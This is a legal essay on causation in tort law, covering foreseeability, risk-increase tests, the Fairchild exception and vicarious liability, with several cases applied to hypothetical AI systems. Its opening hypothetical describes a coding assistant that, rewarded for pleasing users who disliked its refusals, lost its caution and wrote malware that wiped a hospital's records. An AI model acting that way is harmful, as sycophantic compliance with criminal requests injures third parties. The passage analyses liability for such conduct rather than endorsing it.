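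A more specific description is that a system rewarded for pleasing its users lost its caution about malware, and a criminal exploited this. Under this description, the result depends on the date. Before anyone had described this kind of failure, the developer would have resembled the ship's operators in the dock's case, who could not have known that the oil would burn. After the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its warning in January 2026, the developer looks much more like the engineer in the shipowners' case, who ought to have known of a small risk and could have acted on it. The hospital should then satisfy the foreseeability test.

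The developer's lawyers will prefer a narrower description of the harm. In its sixth month, after thousands of irritated security staff had marked down its refusals, the assistant wrote a particular program for a particular criminal, who used it to wipe one hospital's records. Nobody could have foreseen that, so the hospital loses on this description. Hughes and the burning rat case count against the developer, because the courts did not require anyone to foresee the exact course of events. Doughty is the developer's best authority, particularly if the assistant became less cautious through an effect of training that nobody yet understood.

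Under section 29, the answer depends on what kind of carelessness the hospital can prove. If it can prove that the developer left the learning switched on and never rechecked CodeBot's refusals, its loss is within the risk, because that conduct was careless due to the danger that CodeBot would start helping criminals. If it can prove only that the developer skipped a test for slow or faulty code, its loss is outside the risk, even if the test would have delayed the update and prevented the attack.

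## The speeding tram, the falling tree and the risk-increase test

Courts can also limit liability by asking whether the careless conduct made such an accident more likely. The usual illustration is *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision. Bryan Berry was driving a tram through the borough in a violent storm when the wind blew down a large chestnut tree, which crushed the tram's roof and injured him. A jury found that the borough had been negligent in leaving the tree standing. The borough replied that Berry had been speeding. Its ordinance limited trams to eight miles an hour, and he had apparently been going a good deal faster.

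The disputed carelessness was that of the plaintiff, Berry. At that time, people whose negligence contributed to their own injury normally recovered nothing, so the borough needed only to connect his speed to the accident. Its lawyers argued that Berry's particular speed had brought the tram under the tree when the tree fell.

Justice Fell called this argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical". He thought it "the merest chance" that the speed had brought the tram there just then, since the same thing could have happened to a slow tram, and a fast one might have got past in time. Fell thought the answer might be different if the tree had fallen in front of the tram, because the speed might then have prevented Berry from stopping. The borough also argued that the speed had made the injuries worse. Fell accepted that it might have, but saw no way for a jury to separate the extra injury from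 what a man in a slower tram would have suffered, and Berry kept his damages.

### Seconds under the tree

The borough had a good argument under the but-for test. Suppose Berry set off half a mile before the tree, travelled at 16 miles an hour and reached it in just under two minutes. At the legal speed he would have covered a quarter of a mile in that time, and the tree would have landed on empty track.

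To apply the test carefully, according to Robertson (2009), the court imagines the conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. Berry probably would have escaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that one could avoid this result by asking whether speeding as such was necessary for the accident. Arguably it was not, since almost any other speed above the limit would also have missed the tree. But Robertson's method compares what happened with lawful driving, not with speeding at a different rate.

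The chance of the tree hitting the tram on one journey is roughly

P = r × L ÷ v

where r is the chance that the tree falls in any given second, L is the length of track on which it could hit the tram, and v is the tram's speed. Suppose L is 60 feet and r is 1 in 100,000. At 8 miles an hour the tram spends about 5.1 seconds in danger, so the chance is about 5.1 in 100,000. At 16 miles an hour it spends about 2.6 seconds there, and the chance falls by half.

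The result changes a little if a motorman drives back and forth for a whole shift. On a mile-long line, he spends about 41 seconds of every hour in the danger zone at any steady speed, because driving faster makes each pass by the tree shorter but more frequent. Speeding therefore halves the risk per journey and leaves the risk per hour unchanged. Since it raises neither, the borough's defence fails the risk-increase test. Speeding does raise the chance of hitting a tree that has already fallen, because a faster tram needs much more room to stop, which is why Fell treated that case separately.

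### Calabresi, Shavell and section 30

Legal economists later named the distinction. Calabresi (1975), in *Concerning Cause and the Law of Torts*, separated a but-for cause from a "causal link", which exists when an act increases the probability of an injury. Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability in the Law of Torts*, called these retrospective and prospective causation. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, uses Berry as perhaps the sharpest example of the contrast. In retrospect, the speed was necessary for the accident, but viewed from the start of the journey, it did not make such an accident more likely.

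A probability depends on what the person estimating it knows. Calabresi's definition relies on the evidence available to whoever is judging, and concerns what would happen if people repeated the act. Courts have to decide who knows the probabilities, but that question hardly arises in Shavell's formal model, which takes the view from before the accident and starts from known probabilities.

The Restatement (Third) includes a version of the idea. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) reports that it uses the but-for test for factual cause. Section 30 then excludes liability if the careless aspect of the conduct is of a type that does not generally increase the risk of that harm. Because of the word "generally", the court considers speeding as a practice rather than Berry's particular journey. The rule does not depend on what the defendant could have known, so a court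 can presumably use whatever people have learned about such conduct by the time of trial.

### Adequate causation in Germany

German lawyers had been working on the problem since 1888, when Johannes von Kries, a physiologist who also wrote on probability, proposed the theory of adequate causation. Under this theory, a condition is an "adequate" cause of a harm only if it appreciably raised the chance of harm of that kind. *Die Theorie der adäquaten Verursachung* (Lübbe, 1993) credits von Kries with the first explicit and logically convincing use of probabilistic causation in German legal theory.

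Von Kries and two later jurists disagreed about whose knowledge to use when judging how probable a consequence was. Von Kries used the facts that the person acting knew or could have known. Max Rümelin added facts that existed at the time but came to light only afterwards, which makes far more consequences look probable. Ludwig Traeger took a middle position, using the facts that an exceptionally perceptive observer could have noticed, plus any others that the person acting knew.

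Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed Traeger in 1951, with some allowance for fairness. In that case, as summarised in University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a ship's master misstated the ship's width, so lock staff let another ship in beside it and the two got stuck. While the lock keeper was away, the staff raised the water too fast and the second ship sank. The court said that someone who causes an accident is usually liable for the consequences of other people's later conduct, even if that conduct is unskilful.

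The judge considers the particular facts that an "optimal observer" could have seen at the time, plus any others the defendant knew. When applying the general laws that connect such facts to harm, the judge uses everything known by the date of judgment.

German courts do more than compare probabilities. In a case reported in 1952, a man lost a leg after a vehicle hit him, and eight years later he died under artillery fire because he could not reach shelter. Losing a leg surely raised his chance of dying in a bombardment. But the court found no adequate connection, because the theory excludes consequences that arise only in "quite improbable circumstances" (University of Texas School of Law translation). In another decision in the same collection, a typhus inoculation led to an infection and then a fatal tumour. That was also very rare, but the court did not think its rarity ruled out an adequate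 connection. One difference is that the illness developed from the injection without an intervening cause, whereas the man who had lost his leg died because of a war.

### Whether raised risk is a cause

Richard Wright, an American torts scholar, objected in 1985 that the economists were confusing a raised risk with a cause, and restated the objection in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987). For example, a blow to the nose often causes bleeding. Showing that a particular blow caused a particular nosebleed requires establishing that both happened, that the other known conditions for bleeding were present, and that no other plausible explanation accounts for the bleeding. Showing that the blow raised the risk of bleeding requires much less, and is possible even if the nose never bled.

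Under Wright's own test, developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each fire is a cause, although neither passes the but-for test. A comparison of probabilities cannot replace this test because it does not establish what actually happened.

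This matters little to economists who want liability only to influence behaviour. Anyone who thinks liability should follow real injuries can apply the risk-increase test only after the claimant has proved factual cause. The test then limits responsibility and need not be an account of causation. In the artillery case, the German court likewise said that adequacy "is not really a question of causation" but of fair limits on liability. Wright himself treats such limits as a separate, non-causal inquiry, and *Causation* (Wright and Puppe 2016) includes adequacy among them. The objection therefore does little to undermine section 30, but it is much more serious when a court accepts increased risk in place of proof of factual cause.

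### Which facts to hold fixed

Wright's dispute with two other legal economists, William Landes and Richard Posner, raises a further problem. In Weeks v. McNulty, an 1898 Tennessee case, a hotel owner had not installed the fire escapes required by law, and a guest died in a fire. The owner was not held liable because the evidence showed that the guest would not have tried to use them. Landes and Posner explained the result by arguing that the missing fire escapes had not made this guest's death more likely. Wright answered that their absence had plainly raised the risk for everyone in the hotel, including this guest. Landes and Posner replied that it had not raised his risk "given the particular circumstances of the fire".

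Both statements about probability can be true because they hold different facts fixed. Fire escapes save some lives among hotel guests as a whole, but none among guests who would ignore them. Wright correctly argues that Landes and Posner were applying the but-for test, because they relied on facts that came out only after the fire. Every probability depends on a comparison class of this kind, so a party who can choose the class can often determine the result.

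Berry has the same difficulty. If the court holds fixed the second at which the tree fell, the speed raised the chance of a hit from zero to certainty, and the risk-increase test gives the same result as the but-for test. To reach Fell's result, the court has to treat the time of the fall as unknown. But as Grady points out, it must at least know whether the tree fell on the tram or in front of it, because speeding makes only the second accident more likely.

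If the test allows only facts that somebody could have known beforehand, it excludes the timing of the tree's fall but begins to resemble a foreseeability test. If the defendant could not have known that the conduct was dangerous, a probability calculated from the defendant's knowledge will show no increase. Fell relied partly on foresight, adding that the tram's arrival at that moment was something "no foresight could have predicted".

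The German division of knowledge offers a partial answer. In the Wagon Mound case that the dock owner lost in 1961, nobody was expected to know that furnace oil could burn on water. But an observer could have seen the oil and the welding, and by the time of the trial everyone knew that such oil could catch fire. Judged by those facts and that later knowledge, the spill raised the chance of a fire, so the dock owner would have had a good argument on this point. By the same reasoning, a court could hold the developer of a learning system liable for a danger that researchers discovered only after the accident. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, which normally depends on what the developer should have foreseen.

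It is only a partial answer because the line between particular facts and general laws is not always clear. If a model has learned to trust messages in a certain format, that could be a fact about one system that an observer at the time could not have noticed, or an instance of a general law about how such models learn. The developer will prefer the first description, and the injured person will prefer the second.

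### Grady's objections to Shavell

Grady accepts that Berry's accident was coincidental and applies the same reasoning to the borough. Leaving a rotten tree beside the line did raise the chance of a direct hit. The test therefore counts the borough's carelessness but not Berry's, as the court did.

Grady objects to Shavell's use of the idea in strict liability, where a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Shavell would generally include an accident within the scope of liability only if the defendant's failure to take a different level of care helped cause it. Grady answers that calling an injury coincidental always presupposes some precaution that the defendant could have taken but did not. A claimant has to name that precaution in a negligence case, but nobody names one in strict liability, so the court has nothing to compare the defendant's conduct with.

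Shavell's theory also seems to predict the wrong cases. It excludes accidents that more care would not have prevented, but American courts impose strict liability on activities such as fumigation with poisonous gas partly because reasonable care cannot remove the danger. In negligence, Shavell's formal model implied that defendants should pay for large losses but not small ones, which he rejected as unrealistic. He instead argued less formally, likening careless people to people under strict liability. Grady is not persuaded, because careless people normally pay only for accidents that reasonable care would have prevented, and so pay less.

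A defender of the test could compare carrying on the activity with not carrying it on at all. Grady accepts that courts ask whether an activity caused the harm, but thinks this excludes little beyond accidents that would have happened anyway. *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability under the Negligence Rule* (Shavell, 2024) has since proposed something similar for negligence. Because it can be too hard to prove what would have happened at the legal speed, Shavell would make a speeding driver liable if the accident would not have happened had the driver stayed off the road. This is a but-for test with a different baseline, and it would have helped the borough, since no tree would have hit Berry if he had not been driving.

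### An update that makes one failure rarer and another commoner

Any version of the risk-increase test needs a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the but-for test needs one, because a court that removes the defendant's act must decide what to imagine in its place.

Take a hypothetical AI system that checks prescriptions in hospitals. Its developer retrains it every month. The latest update made it better at catching wrong doses and worse at noticing that two drugs are dangerous together. Suppose that testing gives these figures for injuries per million prescriptions:

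| What the hospital uses | Missed drug interactions | Wrong doses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Updated version | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Previous version | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Model frozen at release | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| No system, pharmacists only | 14 | 1 | 15 |

A patient injured by a missed interaction can argue that the update raised the risk from 4 to 6. The developer can answer that the risk was 9 with the frozen model and 14 with pharmacists working alone. For a patient injured by a wrong dose, the update reduced the risk from 7 to 2, and the frozen model also carried a higher risk. This patient can rely only on the comparison with pharmacists working alone, whose risk was 1. If the court describes the harm as "injury from a prescription error", the updated version carries a lower risk than all three alternatives, so neither patient passes the test.

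Robertson's method gives a principled way to choose the baseline, at least in negligence. The baseline is the defendant's conduct with the alleged carelessness corrected and nothing else changed. If the patient argues that the developer should have kept the previous version until it had tested the new one, the baseline is the previous version. If the patient argues that the developer should never have let the system learn after release, the baseline is the frozen model. If the patient argues that nobody should have used such a system at all, the baseline is no system.

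The right alternative may not be among the three in the table. Suppose that a cheap test would have revealed the problem with drug interactions, and that the developer could have fixed it without losing the improvement in doses. The lawful alternative would then have been a repaired update with 4 missed interactions and 2 wrong doses. Compared with that update, the actual one raised the risk of missed interactions and increased the total from 6 to 8. If no such repair was possible, the patient will struggle to show that releasing the update was careless, since it prevented five injuries for every two it added.

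The answer can also differ between the developer and the hospital. The developer chose between the new version and the old one, while the hospital's main choice may have been whether to use the system at all. On these figures, the developer's update raised the risk of a missed interaction, although the hospital's decision to use the system had lowered it. The update lowered the risk of a wrong dose, which the hospital's decision had raised. A patient who sues the right company could therefore still lose if the claim is based on a decision that did not raise the risk of the harm they suffered.

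Average rates may still not show how the update changed a particular patient's risk. The extra missed interactions might all involve one uncommon heart drug, with everyone else's risk unchanged. If the developer has kept the old version, an expert can run both versions many times on the injured patient's own prescription. Suppose the old version detects the interaction in 95 runs out of 100 and the new one in 40. That is much better evidence than the average, and it also strongly supports factual cause. But it only compares the new version with the old one, and the patient would still need a reason why the developer should have kept the old version in use.

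## McGhee, Fairchild and Clements on risk in place of proof of cause

An expert can compare two versions of a prescription checker only if somebody has kept the old one, and evidence that good is often missing. It may then be clear that the defendant was careless and that the claimant suffered the kind of injury that care should prevent, but no one can show that care would have prevented this particular injury. Under the but-for test, the claimant loses. In the tram case, the court excused conduct that was a cause in fact because the conduct had not increased the risk. From 1972 onwards, British courts also counted increased risk in the claimant's favour, sometimes accepting it in place of proof that the conduct was a cause at all.

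### The brick kilns

The House of Lords made the first such decision in *McGhee v. National Coal Board* (1972). McGhee was a labourer at a Scottish brickworks. One Thursday in March 1967 his employer moved him to the brick kilns, which were much hotter and dustier than his usual workplace. There were no showers, so he cycled home each day caked in sweat and dust. By Sunday his skin was irritated, and doctors later diagnosed dermatitis.

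The Coal Board accepted that the kilns had caused the disease and that it should have provided showers. But McGhee had not shown that the Board was careless in having him work in the dust, so he had to connect the disease with riding home unwashed. The medical witnesses agreed that washing would have reduced the risk, but neither would say that it would probably have prevented the disease. McGhee's own expert said that nobody could give a percentage for such things.

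Lord Reid relied on Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), in which a man's lung disease came from dust from two sources, only one of which his employer should have controlled. The man won because the dust from that source had materially contributed to the disease. Reid thought dermatitis might begin in either of two ways. Small abrasions might accumulate until the skin gave way, in which case the ride home had contributed just as the dust had. Or the disease might start at a single abrasion, in which case extra abrasions would only give it more places to start. Nobody knew which was right, but Reid held that it did not matter, because from a practical point of view he saw no substantial difference between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to it.

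Lord Wilberforce was more open about what the court was doing. He thought it "something of a fiction" to infer that the missing showers had contributed, since the medical expert had declined to say so. He asked who should suffer from the gap in medical knowledge, and chose the employer, who had created the risk and must have foreseen that it might cause harm. Foreseeability still mattered, because McGhee first had to show that a reasonable employer would have provided showers.

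Lord Salmon tested the ordinary rule with invented figures. He reasoned that if men faced a 52% risk of dermatitis with showers and a 90% risk without them, the employer would escape liability, because the man would probably have fallen ill anyway. If the risks were 48% and 60%, the employer would be liable, though it had added much less risk. He said such results made no sense.

His second result is wrong, because he used the odds before anyone fell ill. If r₀ is the risk with proper care and r₁ the risk without it, and the carelessness only ever adds cases, then for someone who already has the disease:

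P(carelessness was the cause) = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

This exceeds one half only if the carelessness more than doubled the risk, so English lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test. Salmon's figures give 42% in the first case and 20% in the second, so both men lose. His complaint still holds after the correction, because an employer that raised the risk from 52% to 90% would cause 38 extra cases among every hundred men and pay for none of them.

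### Wilsher: five possible causes

The House of Lords took a narrower approach in Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988). A baby born three months early went blind after hospital staff carelessly gave him too much oxygen. Excess oxygen can cause this kind of blindness, but so can four other conditions, and he had had all four. The Court of Appeal had found for him. In Lord Justice Mustill's version of the rule, a person who wrongly creates or increases a risk "is taken to have caused" an injury of the kind risked.

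The House of Lords reversed the decision in Wilsher, adopting the dissent of Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson. Everyone in McGhee knew that brick dust had caused the disease and doubted only which period of exposure was responsible, whereas the oxygen in Wilsher might have had nothing to do with the blindness. Failing to guard against one of five possible causes is not evidence that it caused the harm. Lord Bridge added that McGhee had laid down no new principle and was only a robust finding of fact.

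### Fairchild: several employers and one cancer

Fourteen years later, the House of Lords in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) rejected Bridge's reading of McGhee but kept the result in Wilsher. The claims concerned mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Asbestos causes nearly all cases, and the disease usually appears several decades after exposure. Each victim had worked for several employers, all of whom had carelessly exposed him to asbestos dust. More dust meant more risk, but the disease could have come from one fibre, a few or many. No doctor could say whose dust had caused it, so each employer could blame the others.

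The Lords allowed the claims. Lord Bingham limited his decision to cases that met six conditions. In outline, more than one employer must have broken a duty to protect the worker from this known danger, and the worker must have the disease. Any cause other than asbestos at work must be effectively ruled out, and the limits of science must prevent proof of which employer was responsible. He admitted that an employer might pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought it a greater injustice to leave the victim with nothing. If such claims failed, an employer could avoid all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to too much asbestos.

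### Barker and payment by share of risk

Bingham had not said what should happen if some of the exposure was nobody's fault, or was the victim's own fault. That question reached the House of Lords in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). The dead man had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another, and later for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent, and the trial judge had made the second pay for the whole loss, less 20% for the man's carelessness while self-employed.

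The Lords held that the Fairchild exception still applied, because the difficulty of proof was the same whoever was responsible for the other exposure. But Lord Hoffmann insisted that the rival sources must have worked by the same mechanism. He did not think a smoker with lung cancer could use the exception against an employer who had exposed him to asbestos.

A majority of the Lords also reduced the damages to the employer's share of the total risk. Under this approach, called proportionate liability, a defendant pays damages in proportion to the probability that its wrong caused the harm. The usual rule when several wrongs cause a single injury is joint and several liability, which lets the claimant recover full damages from any one wrongdoer. Hoffmann thought that rule was fair to people who had caused an injury, but not to people who only might have caused it. He compared the employers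 to people holding different numbers of tickets in a raffle. He also pointed to American cases in which nobody could tell which of about 300 manufacturers had made the drug that harmed a particular woman, and the courts made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market.

The reduction could cost victims a great deal. Another claim in the Barker appeals concerned a Mr Patterson, who had four employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of his period of exposure, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. If his loss was £200,000 and the court divided the risk by time alone, the solvent employers together owed about £33,600. Parliament reversed this part of Barker within months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for the whole loss and may seek contributions from the others.

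The Act covers only mesothelioma, so liability in proportion to risk survived for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung-cancer claim against six successive employers, the trial judge ordered each to pay in proportion to the risk it had added. British courts have not made proportionate liability a general rule. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), there was a 25% chance that a hospital's delay had deprived a boy of the healthy use of his hip, but the Lords refused to award him a quarter of the damages.

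### Full damages for an 18% increase

The exception and the Act together produced a severe result in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello had worked for 18 years at a factory where her employer exposed her to low levels of asbestos. She had also breathed in small amounts from the general air. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18%. By the formula above, the chance that the work had caused her death was roughly 15%. The judge dismissed the claim because the employer had not doubled her risk.

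The Supreme Court held the employer liable in full. The exception applied even with only one wrongdoer, and the claimant needed to show only a more than trivial increase in risk. Employers can still dispute whether they increased the risk by that much. In *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited*, a garage admitted unsafe practices that had produced clouds of asbestos dust, but denied that they had materially increased the victim's risk.

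Lord Phillips asked why, if judges in these cases can divide the risk between employers, they can't use the same figures to decide who probably caused the disease. He answered that the figures are not good enough. Scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes mesothelioma, and early and late exposures might work together, so an employer's share of the dust may not match its chance of having caused the disease. He added that the exception might disappear if scientists came to understand the disease better.

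### Canada confines the exception

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012) set narrower limits. A man was driving an overloaded motorcycle in wet weather, with his wife behind him, at 120 km/h or more in a 100 km/h zone. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, which deflated, and the motorcycle crashed. The wife suffered a brain injury. An expert witness for the husband said the crash would have happened even at a lawful speed and weight. The trial judge disagreed, but thought the limits of accident reconstruction prevented the wife from proving otherwise. He found the husband liable for contributing to the risk.

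The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by seven votes to two. Chief Justice McLachlin held that a claimant may rely on raised risk only where several people were careless and the injury would not have happened without the carelessness of at least one of them, but nobody can tell whose. She gave the example of Cook v. Lewis (1951), in which two hunters fired at almost the same moment and one hit a third man. The victim had proved that the two hunters between them wronged him, and it would have been unfair to let each escape liability by blaming the other. Mrs Clements was suing one person, so the ordinary test applied.

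McLachlin softened this by saying that the but-for test does not require scientific precision. A judge can use common sense to infer cause, and the defendant can answer with evidence that the accident would have happened anyway. She also quoted Lord Mansfield's eighteenth-century maxim that courts should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce.

Clements narrowed an earlier Canadian decision, Resurfice v. Hanke (2007). Slaw's *SCC Clarifies but for Impossibility in Clements v. Clements* described the Resurfice principle as allowing the exception where but-for cause was impossible to prove. Cheifetz (2024), in *The Resurfice Exception*, argued that a court applying it had let the claimant win without finding factual cause. McLachlin took much the same view, calling proof of factual cause and liability without it "two different beasts". *The Rise and Fall of Plaintiff-Friendly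 Causation* treats Clements as the point where Canadian law stopped moving in claimants' favour.

### An overdose and a rare disease

Guido Calabresi wrote about raised risk as a scholar and later had to apply the idea as a judge. In 1989 a naval hospital pharmacy in Connecticut told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. She took that dose for a month, then the maximum dose for about two more months. That autumn doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung condition, and she died in 1991. So few people had taken such a high dose that no one could link it to the disease statistically.

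In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998) separated the question of whether the drug had caused the patient's illness from whether the overdose had, since the permitted dose might also have made her ill. A lung specialist's evidence was enough for the first question, because the specialist had ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease and the timing fitted. Calabresi compared the second question with a speeding car that crashes, where the car plainly helped to cause the crash but this does not prove that its speed did.

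Earlier courts had wanted direct evidence on this second point. According to Casebriefs' *Zuchowicz v. United States*, the opinion allows a court to find cause if the conduct was wrong because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then happened. The court in *Zuchowicz* upheld an award of just over a million dollars.

Zuchowicz differs from Fairchild because the court found that the overdose probably did cause the death. The claimant then recovers full damages without any special rule, and a defendant with good contrary evidence can defeat the inference. But by the formula above, the overdose was the probable cause only if it more than doubled the risk, and nobody knew whether it had. Wilsher was similar in some ways, since excess oxygen raises the risk of the blindness that occurred, but the child lost. The main difference is that his blindness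 had four other possible causes, while the specialist in Zuchowicz had ruled out the other known causes.

Abraham (2013) calls Zuchowicz the most provocative of the "self-proving" causation cases. Abraham worries that courts in such cases often have only intuition, and no settled legal standard, for judging whether they have classified the facts properly.

### Objections to relaxing proof of cause

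Lord Justice Diplock said in 1962 that a careless defendant is a wrongdoer only in respect of the damage actually caused, not "a wrongdoer at large". A court that accepts proof of increased risk in place of proof of cause will sometimes make the wrong person pay. Lord Rodger answered in Fairchild that refusing to accept it also produces mistakes, because some of the employers who escape liability did cause the disease.

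The ordinary rule makes mistakes too. Lord Brown gave the example of a worker who loses a finger after the employer failed to supply gloves. The worker recovers in full if there is a 60% chance that he would have worn them, but recovers nothing if the chance is 40%. Brown thought this rough justice acceptable because it sometimes favours claimants and sometimes defendants. The exception removes that balance. If it carries full damages, a defendant pays for the whole loss on a 15% chance of having caused it, and no group of claimants with weak evidence loses in return.

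Proportionate damages largely answer this objection. Suppose a hundred cancer victims each worked for the same four careless employers, and each employer created a quarter of the risk. Each employer probably caused about 25 of the cancers. Under the but-for test none of them pays anything, while under Barker each pays a quarter of every claim, which adds up to the cost of 25 cancers. The calculation fails if the risk figures are poor, as Phillips thought they were for asbestos.

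The boundaries of the exception are also hard to defend. The judges in Fairchild each described them differently. Hoffmann said in that case that it should not matter whether one kind of dust or two had caused the cancer, but four years later he said he had been wrong to reject the single-agent limit. Brown saw no logical stopping place between the several careless employers in Fairchild and the single one in Sienkiewicz, and he sometimes had trouble telling single-agent cases from the rest. He concluded that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril". Mustill's broad rule in Wilsher would have been more consistent, but it would have changed the law for nearly every kind of injury.

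Hoffmann had justified proportionate damages in Barker by treating the risk itself as the harm, since a risk can be divided and a death cannot. Rodger replied in dissent that the victims had sued over a disease, not over being at risk. He quoted an older judge who had asked scornfully whether, when two dogs worry a sheep to death, the law should say that each half killed it.

Rodger seems right that the harm is the disease. If the risk were the harm, anyone exposed to asbestos could sue immediately, and Hoffmann accepted that they cannot sue unless they fall ill. But proportionate damages do not depend on Hoffmann's theory. The employer's lawyer had argued only that a court which relaxes the proof of cause for fairness may reduce the damages for the same reason. Lady Hale accepted the reduction while agreeing with Rodger about the harm.

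### Missing logs, lost versions and shared training

Suppose a developer carelessly retrains its prescription checker and keeps no logs of what the system learned. The checker then misses a dangerous combination of drugs, and a patient is injured. The patient's claim probably does not satisfy the conditions in Fairchild. Rodger described the exception as one for claimants who have proved all they possibly can and could prove the rest only with further scientific knowledge. Here, the developer could have prevented the gap in the evidence by keeping logs.

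The patient may do better with Mansfield's maxim, under which a judge can infer cause from fairly slight proof if the developer could have kept the evidence and did not. The patient still needs some evidence connecting the careless retraining with the missed warning. The EU's 2024 product liability directive goes further, allowing courts to presume a causal link in some circumstances. If the only carelessness was not keeping logs, the patient must also show that somebody would have read them in time to repair the system.

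Sometimes nobody can recreate the version that was running on the day. This is usually another case of missing records, since the developer could have saved a copy. Randomness is a harder problem. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so even a saved copy may give the warning on one run and omit it on the next. Experts can then measure only how often each version fails. At the failure rates assumed earlier, 5% for the old version and 60% for the new one, the formula gives a 92% chance that the update was the cause, so the patient needs no exception. If the old version's rate were 40%, the chance would be only a third.

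Judges may hesitate to decide on such figures alone. In Sienkiewicz, Lord Rodger wanted some non-statistical evidence as well. Lady Hale observed that twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones on the road does not prove that a blue one ran somebody over. Tests on the patient's own prescription should be more persuasive than taxi numbers, because they reproduce much of what happened to that patient.

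If the patient needs the exception, the outcome may depend on what else could have caused the harm. If a pharmacist may have overlooked a clear warning, or the hospital's records may have omitted one of the drugs, the case resembles Wilsher and the patient probably loses, because these causes work differently from a faulty update. If the only other possible cause is what the same system had learned earlier from properly checked data, the case is closer to McGhee, where one substance did the damage and only part of the exposure was wrongful. A Canadian court would still refuse the exception, because only one party was careless.

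Suppose that the developer and two hospital groups all carelessly train one system on badly checked corrections, and it learns to ignore the dangerous drug combination. If the patient can show that the system would not have learned this without their carelessness, but not whose corrections were responsible, the case appears to meet even the conditions in Clements. If ordinary users also supplied bad corrections without being careless, the patient may no longer be able to show that anybody's carelessness was necessary. British law is more favourable to the patient, because under Barker an innocent source does not rule out the exception, though each careless party would pay only its share. A court could not safely divide the shares by counting corrections, since a few about one drug may matter more than thousands about others.

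All this assumes judges would extend the exception to software, and Brown warned that claimants outside mesothelioma should expect little flexibility. The patient's lawyers will often have a safer argument. Training usually makes many small adjustments to the same weights, so a harmful tendency may build up from everyone's corrections combined, as the dust built up in Bonnington. Each careless party has then materially contributed to the injury itself, and if the injury cannot be divided, each is liable for all of it under the ordinary rules. That argument is weaker for a system that learns by storing notes, because a single bad note may be the whole cause. But an expert can often find that note, delete it and see whether the warning returns.

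## Bushey, Bazley and liability for the risks an enterprise creates

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, or respondeat superior, courts also use raised risk to decide when a business must pay for a wrong its employee committed. In these cases it is clear who did the harm, and the employer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* quotes the usual condition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, that the employee "commits a tort while acting within the scope of employment". That condition is hard to apply when an employee does something no employer would want. An American court in 1968 and the Canadian Supreme Court in 1999 resolved such cases by considering the risks of the employer's enterprise, and both explained why foreseeability in the negligence sense was the wrong measure.

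### The sailor and the drydock

In March 1963 the Coast Guard ship Tamaroa was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. The repair contract gave the crew access to the ship at all times. Shortly after midnight a seaman named Lane came back from shore leave, very drunk. On his way along the dock wall he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, which opened the valves that let water into the dock. About forty minutes later the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The dock's owner, Ira S. Bushey & Sons, sued the government.

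The government relied on a rule that employees act within the scope of employment only if they are trying, at least in part, to serve the employer. Judges had interpreted this rule broadly. In 1936 Learned Hand held that a drunken boatswain who hit a man in his bunk and ordered him to get to work might have thought he was acting for the ship. But nobody could suggest how Lane might have thought turning the wheels would help the Coast Guard.

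In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1967), the trial judge, Weinstein, held the government liable, partly because he expected this to allocate the costs of accidents more efficiently. Friendly, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in 1968, agreed with the result but doubted the economic argument. He reasoned that making an enterprise pay improves efficiency only if the cost leads it to consider how to prevent a repeat, and he was not convinced that the Coast Guard would screen its sailors any better. The dock's owner could have put locks on the valves, as most modern drydocks had, and was more likely to do so if it bore such losses itself.

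Friendly relied instead on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot fairly disclaim accidents "characteristic of its activities". He drew on a treatise by Fowler Harper and Fleming James to distinguish this test from foreseeability in negligence. In negligence, foresight matters because it should prompt a careful person to take precautions. An employer, however careful, should also expect the harm its activity will probably cause over the years.

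Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that one return from shore leave in 50,000 ends in damage, averaging $100,000. The expected loss is $2 per return. If escorting each sailor to his bunk would cost $20, not doing so isn't negligent under Hand's formula. But a service with half a million returns a year should expect about ten such accidents, costing $1 million, and can budget for them. Friendly therefore found it enough that seamen often drink on leave and that a crew crossing a drydock might damage it. He considered it "immaterial" that nobody could have foreseen what Lane did.

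Friendly also gave examples of harm outside the rule. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar or caused a street accident on his way back, because such risks are no different from those of ordinary life. It also would not have been liable if he had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

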